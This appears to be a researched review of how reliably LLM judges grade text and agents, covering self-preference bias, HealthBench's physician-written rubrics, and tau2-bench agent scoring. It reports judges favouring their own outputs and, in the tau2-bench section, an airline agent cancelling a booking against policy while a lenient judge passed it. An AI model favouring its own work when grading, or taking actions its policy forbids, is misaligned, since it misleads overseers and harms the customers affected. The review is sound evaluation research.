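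Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether LLM judges prefer texts because they wrote them. With simple prompts, all three models tested could tell their own outputs from other texts more than half the time. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) made this recognition nearly perfect. When the researchers used fine-tuning to strengthen or weaken recognition, self-preference rose and fell linearly with it. They also fine-tuned the models on other properties of the texts to check whether something else caused the effect.

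Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, object that a model comparing its own text with another's may pick its own because that text is better. This is a fair criticism of the raw preference, but it is less persuasive against the fine-tuning result, since better writing alone wouldn't make a model's preference for its own text change with its ability to recognise that text.

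Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a rival explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which is that judges prefer text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | everything before it) )

where p is the probability that the judge assigns to each token. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely, so its own text tends to have a low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. On this account, the judge doesn't need to recognize anything, and its own answers benefit only because they read smoothly to it.

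One way to test the two explanations is to give the judge an equally predictable text by someone else. If predictability causes the bias, the judge should favour that text just as much. If recognition causes it, the judge should favour the text only when it mistakes the text for its own. Another test is to add a false authorship label, which changes who the judge is told wrote the text but leaves the text itself the same. The explanations may also overlap, since a model could recognize its own writing by its low perplexity.

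### False authorship labels

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from their experiment by having models choose story elements instead of writing stories. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence elements, such as events and characters, and had each model choose 20 for a single story, 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the selections still differed recognisably between models.

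Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections near the top. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than others'. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.181 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A separate analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but it found considerable variation between judges, so some may favour themselves while others do the opposite.

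In the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had scored almost equally. They then showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, and which model had actually made the selection had no significant effect. Relative to their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label and lower under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores, by 0.28 points, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them, by 0.34.

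Predictability can't explain a change in score when the selection stays the same. Chae and colleagues also cite the lack of self-preference in the unlabelled test as evidence against the predictability explanation. This is less convincing because every judge read the same 200 ready-made sentences, so a preference for smooth wording could have had little effect.

The label effect was smaller and less uniform with longer texts. On 85 pairs of research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

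### Several judges on the same answers

LLM judges favour their own answers in ordinary prose even when the answers are unlabelled. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without model names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria from the prompt. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

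Part of the 1.22-place difference arises because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. The seven outside rankings of any answer are therefore already lowered by those judges' preference for their own answers. If all eight judges are equally biased, each moves its own answer up by seven-eighths of 1.22, or about 1.07 places.

The comparison also doesn't include a physician's assessment of the answers. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is the standard treatment will recommend it when answering and favour answers that recommend it when judging. Without a physician's assessment, a model that is right when the other seven are wrong would look just as biased. The first case is a serious problem for a developer because the judge can't catch mistakes it shares with the author, whether or not it recognizes its own writing.

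Koyama and colleagues found bias in the same direction when models judged image captions. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without. The researchers averaged the scores for each pairing of a judge model with a writer model. They standardized these averages first by judge, to remove differences in strictness, and then by writer, to remove differences in quality. All 12 models favoured their own captions, both with and without the references. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which described stacked wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most other judges scored that caption below their own averages.

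The sizes of the self-preference scores are harder to interpret. With references, they ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, but the unit is the spread among the 12 judges, not points on the grading scale. A small difference can therefore produce a large score if the other judges nearly agree. Ignoring the picture is a separate fault from self-preference. Lee, Park and Im (2026) found in *MM-JudgeBias* that many of 26 image judges still gave high scores after a black rectangle had replaced the image.

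Soumik built a round-robin test of 100 answer pairs for the five judges in his study, with 25 pairs for each of four match-ups: Llama against Gemini Pro, Llama against Claude, GPT-4o against Gemini Pro, and GPT-4o against Claude. He randomized the order, and each judge's model family wrote one of the answers in 50 of the pairs. The judges' individual scores are in the accompanying data files, not the paper. For an earlier set of 50 pairs, all Gemini against Claude, the paper reports that the judges' preferences varied and did not consistently favour their own family.

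Even a clear result on these pairs would be hard to attribute to self-preference. Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict, but the models wrote their answers independently, so one may be more accurate or complete. The judges' preference for formatting could also produce such a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version on every math question, but had much weaker preferences or none in creative writing. A model that formats its answers heavily and prefers heavy formatting will seem to favour its own answers.

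### How much predictability explains

Awuni and colleagues measured predictability directly by recording the probabilities each judge assigned to the answers. Judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the same-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant. This supports Wataoka and colleagues, but family and predictability are so closely correlated that a regression can't show which one changes the verdict.

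Comparing answers in different languages is a way to study the effect of predictability separately from authorship. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to exam questions, using professional translations of the same test into 14 languages. When only one answer was in English, most judges leaned towards it, despite a prompt instruction to ignore language. The judges differed more when the question was also in the non-English language. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B leaned towards the language of the question.

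A preference for predictable text explains only part of why judges favour English answers, which have lower perplexity. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when its competitor was in Chinese than when both were in English. Language explained the most beyond perplexity for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

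These results probably understate the role of predictability. To measure perplexity fairly, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's own style, and they acknowledge that errors in this step could exaggerate the importance of language. Still, a preference for predictable text seems to be one of several influences.

The judges were also less accurate when both answers were in the same non-English language. Accuracy was highest for European languages, lower for Asian ones and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than chance. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in math and engineering.

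### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Hiding the source takes little effort and prevents the label effect. It matters most where a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the prompt may then tell the judge that it wrote the text. But the judges in the medical study were already blind, and when Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names on 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. This result may differ from the label experiment because a real name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite a study in which the label "Claude" raised the scores that several companies' models gave.

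A judge from another model family doesn't grade its own answers, but it can still favour some models over others. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other's outputs, and that LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models trained partly on data from the LLaVA line. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training data, so an outsider can't easily tell which models are related. Combining five judges nearly eliminated self-preference in the caption experiment, but the researchers used thousands of human ratings to choose and weight them.

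Judges from different model families also share some biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. LLM judges' ratings matched the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. Adding more LLM judges would not have revealed this difference.

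How much self-preference matters depends on the comparison. If a developer uses one of its models to compare two versions of another, the judge may favour both about equally, and much of the bias may cancel out. The risk is greater when the judge compares a model from its own family with one from outside it, or when one version was trained on the judge's outputs and writes like it.

Of these remedies, only human labels on a sample provide the quality column in the table at the start. But the sample needs to be fairly large. If people and the judge disagree on 30% of pairs, it takes about 260 labelled pairs to measure the judge's net undeserved preference to within 6.7 points, the average effect Awuni and colleagues found. The labels are also noisy. The two researchers in that study agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs (κ = 0.48). And if the human raters like the same confident tone or tidy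 formatting as the judge, that part of the judge's preference will look deserved.

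## HealthBench: physicians write the criteria and a model checks them

In the experiments so far, people checked verdicts that a judge had already given. In OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, people instead write the criteria before the judge grades anything. 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for grading answers to 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each one. The physicians also decided how much each criterion counts, so the model doesn't have to decide what makes an answer good. Developers write similar criteria for agents, but there the grader checks a record of actions.

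### From criteria to a score

Each conversation has about ten criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Useful content earns points, while errors and unsafe advice lose them. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest concern awareness of context, communication and following instructions. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks each criterion "met" or "not met" independently of the others.

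Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, give the formula for scoring one answer:

score = (points of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of all positive points)

A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. An invented rubric for this question might have five criteria:

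| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | yes | 10 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +6 | yes | 6 |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care, such as loss of bladder control | +5 | no | 0 |
| Advises him to check with a doctor or pharmacist | +4 | yes | 4 |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen to take | −8 | yes | −8 |

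The answer earns 12 of 25 possible points, so it scores 0.48. Without the ibuprofen dose, it would score 20/25, or 0.80. An answer that gave only the dose would score −8/25, or −0.32. A single answer's score can be negative, although the overall average can't.

### How GPT-4.1 compares with physicians

OpenAI checked the grader using 34 "consensus criteria", which describe behaviour that physicians broadly agreed was important. They apply to many conversations, unlike criteria that a physician wrote for just one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion.

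The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so raw agreement would flatter a lenient grader. OpenAI therefore reports macro F1, which counts the two verdicts equally. For each verdict, it first computes

F1 = 2 × (cases where both gave this verdict) / (times the grader gave it + times the physicians gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails. The judge from the first section agreed with a human on 80 of 100 answers. Its F1 is 150/170, or 0.88, for passes but only 10/30, or 0.33, for fails, so its macro F1 is 0.61.

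GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. A grader that marked every criterion as met would get about 0.43, and one that guessed at random but chose "met" as often as the physicians did would get 0.50. When the grader and the physicians mark criteria as met equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so 0.709 corresponds to a κ of about 0.42. That is within the range of 0.38 to 0.51 that newer judges reached on MT-Bench, even though HealthBench's criteria are much narrower than MT-Bench's question of which answer is better.

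The physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's seven themes, so GPT-4.1's overall figure is near the top of that range. OpenAI concluded that the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas also mention agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. Those figures are probably F1 scores too, since the physicians gave conflicting verdicts on only 22.5% of cases.

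Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing information was one identifiable cause, though it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

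Newer graders seem to do better on other sets of criteria. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader set-ups with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria and found F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two physicians. This comparison favours the models because they were scored against verdicts settled after review, while each physician was scored against one colleague's first opinion. Some of those physicians were also revising the criteria as they graded. In a Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026), the F1 between two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers.

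### What the check leaves out

The check covers the 34 shared criteria, but most of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one conversation. GPT-4.1 might grade those better, because they are more specific, or worse, because they require more medical knowledge.

The check also doesn't test whether the criteria are right, and a grader that applies wrong criteria perfectly will still produce a wrong score. When Japanese physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, more than a third of the problems they corrected in quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted eight points for giving desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded seven points for stopping a medication and deducted ten for the same thing.

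Some criteria are right in one country and wrong in another. In a case about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, nine points depended on giving a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 answers from 18 models to the Japanese version of the question. None met that criterion, but 48 did after physicians changed the number to Japan's 119. The score of one answer from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 when graded with the full Japanese rubric. Across all 79 conversations, the models' ranking changed little, so a developer looking only at the leaderboard would not have noticed the problem.

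Finally, the check compares single verdicts, not total scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the default grader in Inspect Evals, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of the 0.16 in OpenAI's paper, while o3 scored 0.505 on a sample of 250 conversations instead of 0.60. The gap between the weak and the strong model shrank by about a third. A grader that makes more mistakes would be expected to have this effect, because it credits the weak model with things it didn't say and misses things the strong model did say. HealthBench scores from different graders are therefore not comparable.

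### Why narrow questions are easier

To give an overall score, a judge has to decide what matters, find it in the answer and weigh it against everything else. With a good criterion, the judge only has to check whether the answer meets it.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how much this helps. They had three models grade 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a plausible falsehood, using increasingly specific rubrics. The result depended heavily on which model did the grading when the rubric was generic, but much less when the rubric listed the expected facts. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

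This may also explain why Hisada and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, agreed with physicians as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did (0.851 and 0.850). Letting Qwen reason before its verdict made it slightly worse.

But a checklist only helps if it contains the right items. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked LLM judges to find incomplete answers among 540 that clinicians had examined for harmful omissions. When a model wrote a checklist for each question and the judges applied it, the judges did no better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, and GPT-5 Mini marked almost every answer as incomplete. The judges did hardly better when they gave overall ratings without a checklist. When judges and clinicians both found an answer incomplete, in this set or in HealthBench, they fully agreed on what was missing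 only 24.6% of the time. So the three models in this study could not easily replace the physicians who write HealthBench's criteria, though none of the three is among today's strongest.

### How many points should a scale have?

If a developer wants a graded score, the range of the scale affects how closely LLM judges' scores match people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human score with the average LLM score using the intraclass correlation (ICC). Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one side is consistently harsher.

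| Scale | ICC, people and LLMs | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest overall with the 0–5 scale, but it was highest with 0–10 on the MT-Bench items and with 0–100 on a test of sentence similarity. Each of the six benchmarks contributed only 25 items, so these exceptions may be noise, and so may the small lead of 0–5 over 0–100.

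The kind of task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.517 for MT-Bench. The judges were also less consistent across scales on open-ended tasks, where the same model could give an answer a relatively high score on one scale and a lower one on another. Scores from different scales are therefore hard to compare, even after converting them to the same range.

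The study didn't test yes/no verdicts, so it doesn't show that they are even better. It also allowed fractions on every scale, so 0–5 and 0–100 differed in range but not in how fine a judge's distinctions could be.

### What a list of criteria misses

In the warfarin example, an answer that recommends paracetamol earns six points even if it recommends ten times the safe dose, because no criterion covers the dose.

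Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model introduce one error at a time, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. When they graded both versions with HealthBench's own rubrics, the two most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half, the original beat the damaged version 59.9% of the time, where 50% would mean that the errors had no effect on the grading. On HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with about two criteria per question, the result was close to 50%.

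Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed especially well on wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics missed most. It is much harder for a physician writing a rubric to foresee every number a model might get wrong than to foresee that an answer might send home a patient who should be in hospital.

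Adding a criterion for each type of error caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it also led the grader to flag real studies as invented, particularly recent ones the grader didn't recognize. Checking each claim with a web search found the inserted error in about 78% of pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody verified whether those were real mistakes. A person would have to review more than half of the answers instead of all of them.

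The formula also doesn't account for how criteria depend on one another. The answer in the table warns the man about ibuprofen and then tells him how much to take. It contradicts itself on the most dangerous point but scores 0.48, while an answer that gives only the warning scores 0.40. When criteria overlap, one good sentence can also earn points twice.

Adding up points rewards answers that mention many things. Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored only 0.13, according to Inspect Evals, even though other physicians had written the criteria. They may have written shorter answers. A longer answer loses points for what it adds only if a negative criterion covers it. This matters more if a developer trains a model on rubric scores. Farrow and colleagues cite a finding that such training can make answers more complete but less factual.

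The number of points each criterion gets is a value judgment. Suppose one answer warns about bleeding and advises asking a pharmacist, for 14 points, while another never mentions bleeding but meets the other three positive criteria, for 15. If the physician had given the warning 12 points instead of 10, the first answer would win by 16 to 15. Medical facts don't determine whether the warning is worth 10 points or 12, and OpenAI's check of the grader didn't test the point values, since the physicians in the check gave only yes/no verdicts.

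The exact weights may matter little for many purposes. DeLucia and colleagues scored reference answers to 1,281 HealthBench conversations, once with the physicians' points and once with equal points for every criterion, and the scores correlated at 0.993. But they left out the negative criteria, where a single large penalty can decide the result. A high correlation across conversations also doesn't guarantee that both weightings will favor the same answer when two answers to one question are close.

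### Rewriting a rubric until the judges agree

When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. One possible fix is to have a model rewrite such criteria until the judges agree, which requires no human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

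The researchers used three sets of human-graded text: the news summaries in SummEval, HealthBench's physician verdicts, and the chat replies in USR. Opus 5.5 first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller clauses; HealthBench's 34 criteria were already separate. The five judges then applied every clause to a fifth of the material, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often the judges disagreed. Opus 5.5 rewrote the most contested ones using the judges' explanations and, where available, examples the judges had unanimously passed or failed. It rewrote at most five clauses per rubric and never more than half. The researchers used human grades only to evaluate the result.

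All five judges graded the remaining material under six versions of each rubric. For one version, a control, Opus 5.5 rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those it had not rewritten before. In the table, "judges" is Krippendorff's α among the five judges, and "people" is the agreement between their combined verdict and human grades. That agreement is measured by rank correlation on SummEval and USR and by macro F1 on HealthBench, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

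| Version of the rubric | SummEval: judges | SummEval: people | HealthBench: judges | HealthBench: people | USR: judges | USR: people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Established grading prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| Split into clauses, not rewritten | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
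| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses made the judges agree more with each other. Their α was 0.069 higher than with the original and 0.074 higher than in the control, so the gain came from choosing the right clauses to rewrite, not from rewriting in general. But the judges did not agree more with the human experts. Their rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

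On the other two sets, the procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. HealthBench was a weak test, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 there, but the drop was not significant after the researchers corrected for making nine comparisons.

On all three sets, rewriting the contested clauses also led to slightly lower agreement with people than rewriting the others. Each of these differences could be due to chance, and Han and Kim warn that their failure to find a change doesn't prove there was none. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so a more varied group might behave differently.

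The HealthBench column shows little sign that newer judges match the physicians' verdicts better than GPT-4.1 did in 2025. With the original criteria, the five judges' majority verdict reached a macro F1 of 0.681, although on a smaller sample that excluded cases where the physicians were tied. OpenAI's official grading prompt scored lowest, at 0.619.

A judge can give a wrong verdict even when its explanation is correct. One criterion is met only if the answer doesn't ask the user for more information. In a trial run, Han and Kim gave the judges an answer that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, a judge from a different company, made the same error without giving an explanation.

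A developer can fix that kind of clause without asking anyone, because its meaning can be worked out from the text. Most unclear clauses can't be resolved this way. In the warfarin rubric, some judges might accept one urgent symptom while others expect several. The developer could get them to agree by requiring three. But if the physician would have accepted one, every judge will now fail some good answers, and the rubric will look better because the judges agree more.

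Disagreement among judges therefore helps find unclear clauses, but it doesn't show what they should mean. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide that. This need not take much expert time, since on HealthBench the procedure picked out only five criteria for a physician to clarify. Confirming that the new wording helped takes more labels. With about 650 graded cases, Han and Kim could measure a change in macro F1 only to within about ±0.02.

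## tau2-bench: four ways of scoring the same agent episodes

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by looking up a booking or changing a database. HealthBench's grader could judge an answer by reading it, since the answer was all the user received. But an agent's closing message may only describe its work, and the description can be wrong or omit something important. A judge therefore needs the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Sometimes it also needs to see the final state of the database or files.

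Im (2026) compared four ways of grading the same customer-service conversations, or episodes, in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The episodes came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy. The LLM judge passed one episode in which the airline's agent cancelled a booking at a customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The agent called the cancellation tool, the database recorded the change, and the conversation ended politely.

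### What each evaluator sees

The benchmark's own database check compares the database after the episode with the correct final state and checks the episode for a list of required actions. It failed the episode above because the booking should still have existed.

The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and returns a pass or a fail. It doesn't see the answer key or the policy. Many companies grade their agents this way because conversations with real customers have no answer key. Im also tested a version of the judge with the full policy document in its prompt.

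The last evaluator is a rule that uses no model. Im calls it the boundary evaluator, but "write check" describes it better. It compares whether the task called for a write, meaning any change to the database, with whether one happened. The cancellation was a write in a task that called for none, so the check failed the episode and labelled the error.

| Evaluator | Conversation | Policy | Answer key |
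|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | no | no | yes |
| LLM judge | yes | no | no |
| LLM judge with policy | yes | yes | no |
| Write check | only whether a write happened | no | only whether a write was due |

### A judge that passes nearly everything

Im ran each of 90 tasks 24 times, with two agent models and several safeguard settings, which gave 2,160 episodes. The judge graded every episode twice and repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of episodes:

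| | Database check passes | Database check fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge passes | 1,136 | 929 | 2,065 |
| Judge fails | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Total | 1,153 | 1,007 | 2,160 |

The judge agreed with the database check only slightly more often than a program that passed every episode, which would have agreed 53.4% of the time, and the judge's κ with the check is about 0.07. The judge's repeatability is also less impressive than it looks, because two graders that each passed 95% of episodes at random would match about 90% of the time.

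The judge passed 929 episodes that the database check failed. In just over half of these, the write check also passed, so the problem was not simply a forbidden or missing write. In the rest, the agent either changed the database when it shouldn't have or didn't change it when it should have.

### What two people decided

To find out which evaluator in the table was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about whether to write. They could read the policy and the full conversation but saw no answer key and no evaluator's verdict. Their κ was 0.69 for the request, 0.48 for the write decision, and only 0.31 for policy compliance, even after they had met to clarify that criterion. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

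The sample contained 11 forbidden writes. The original judge, which saw shortened versions of long conversations, passed all 11, with and without the policy. Im then gave three judges the full conversations. In the table below, sensitivity and specificity refer to whether the agent handled the request correctly. They follow from Im's error rates, which are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

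| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 98% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 100% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 91% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 26% | 100% |
| Write check | 0 | 2 | 97% | 50% |
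| Database check | 0 | 9 | 80% | 84% |

The policy document made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. Without the document, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, did much better than the other two. With it, Sol caught every forbidden write but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found correct in every respect.

One possible reason is that Sol and the annotators read the policy differently. The annotators counted an episode as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge given the whole policy may fail an episode for that mistake. Im doesn't analyse the judge's explanations, so this is only a guess.

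All the evaluators were poor at measuring policy compliance. They matched the annotators' labels 46% to 68% of the time, while answering "compliant" for every episode would have matched 69%. The annotators had trouble agreeing on this question, so unreliable labels may partly explain the low match rates.

### How much the 11 cases prove

Eleven cases are enough to show that the weaker judges miss most forbidden writes. Even for GPT-4.1 mini, which missed 10 of the 11, the lower end of the 95% interval is 59%. Sol missed 6 of the 11, but its interval runs from 23% to 83%, so the study leaves a strong judge's miss rate very uncertain. Some of the 11 cases may also come from repeated runs of the same task, which would make the intervals wider.

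The write check's score is perfect by definition. Im counted an episode among the 11 if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the agent had made a write that the task didn't call for, and the write check flags every such write. The 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the write decision wrong for any reason are a fairer test. The database check failed 40 of them, Sol without the policy failed 34 and the write check failed 24. Most of the errors that the write check missed were required writes that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

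Im found no significant difference between Sol and the write check in overall agreement with the annotators, but noted that this doesn't make them equivalent. They make different mistakes. The write check rarely fails a good episode, while Sol detects more of the bad ones.

The write check also needs part of the answer in advance, namely whether the agent should make a write. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That wouldn't have caught the cancellation in the example, because airlines grant some cancellations, depending on the fare and the timing. A company would have to add those conditions to the check. This may well be worth doing for the riskiest actions, but it is much more work than specifying yes or no for each request type.

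The database check can be wrong too. It disagreed with the annotators about whether the agent handled the request correctly in an estimated 18% of episodes, and they judged about a quarter of the episodes it failed to be correct. Some of these errors may come from the answer key. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of the 50 airline tasks where the policy allows more than one answer. A later release of the benchmark revised all seven, along with 22 others. Two of the revised tasks fall under the same policy clause, yet the agent must allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other.

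The benchmark's predecessor, tau-bench, had similar faults. According to *PolicyBank* (2026), audits found answers in tau-bench that contradicted the policy documents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for such cases. The models read failed runs together with the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

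A database check can also pass an episode it should fail, because it checks only the result. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' writes violated the policy even though the database ended up correct. For instance, an agent might skip a required eligibility check for a customer who happens to be eligible.

If the answer key is wrong about whether the agent should have written to the database, the database check and the write check will both be wrong. But the evidence against the weaker judges doesn't depend on the key. Measured against the human labels alone, GPT-4.1 mini caught only about a tenth of the episodes in which the agent mishandled the request.

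### Web agents: lenient judges and strict rules

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had found the same leniency in the scoring of agents that use websites. Four models worked on 351 tasks, such as buying a product or updating a record in an IT system, and produced 1,302 trajectories. Six experts labelled each trajectory as a success or a failure. On a subset labelled by two experts, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

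None of the 12 LLM judges reached 70% precision, the share of passed trajectories that really succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the real successes. For example, when the expected answer was "Acadia National Park", one rule rejected a full sentence that named the park.

On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study, the success rates came out like this:

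| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated all four agents and the rules underestimated them. The size of the error varied between agents, so a developer could not rely on either method to choose between them. Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL 9 points lower.

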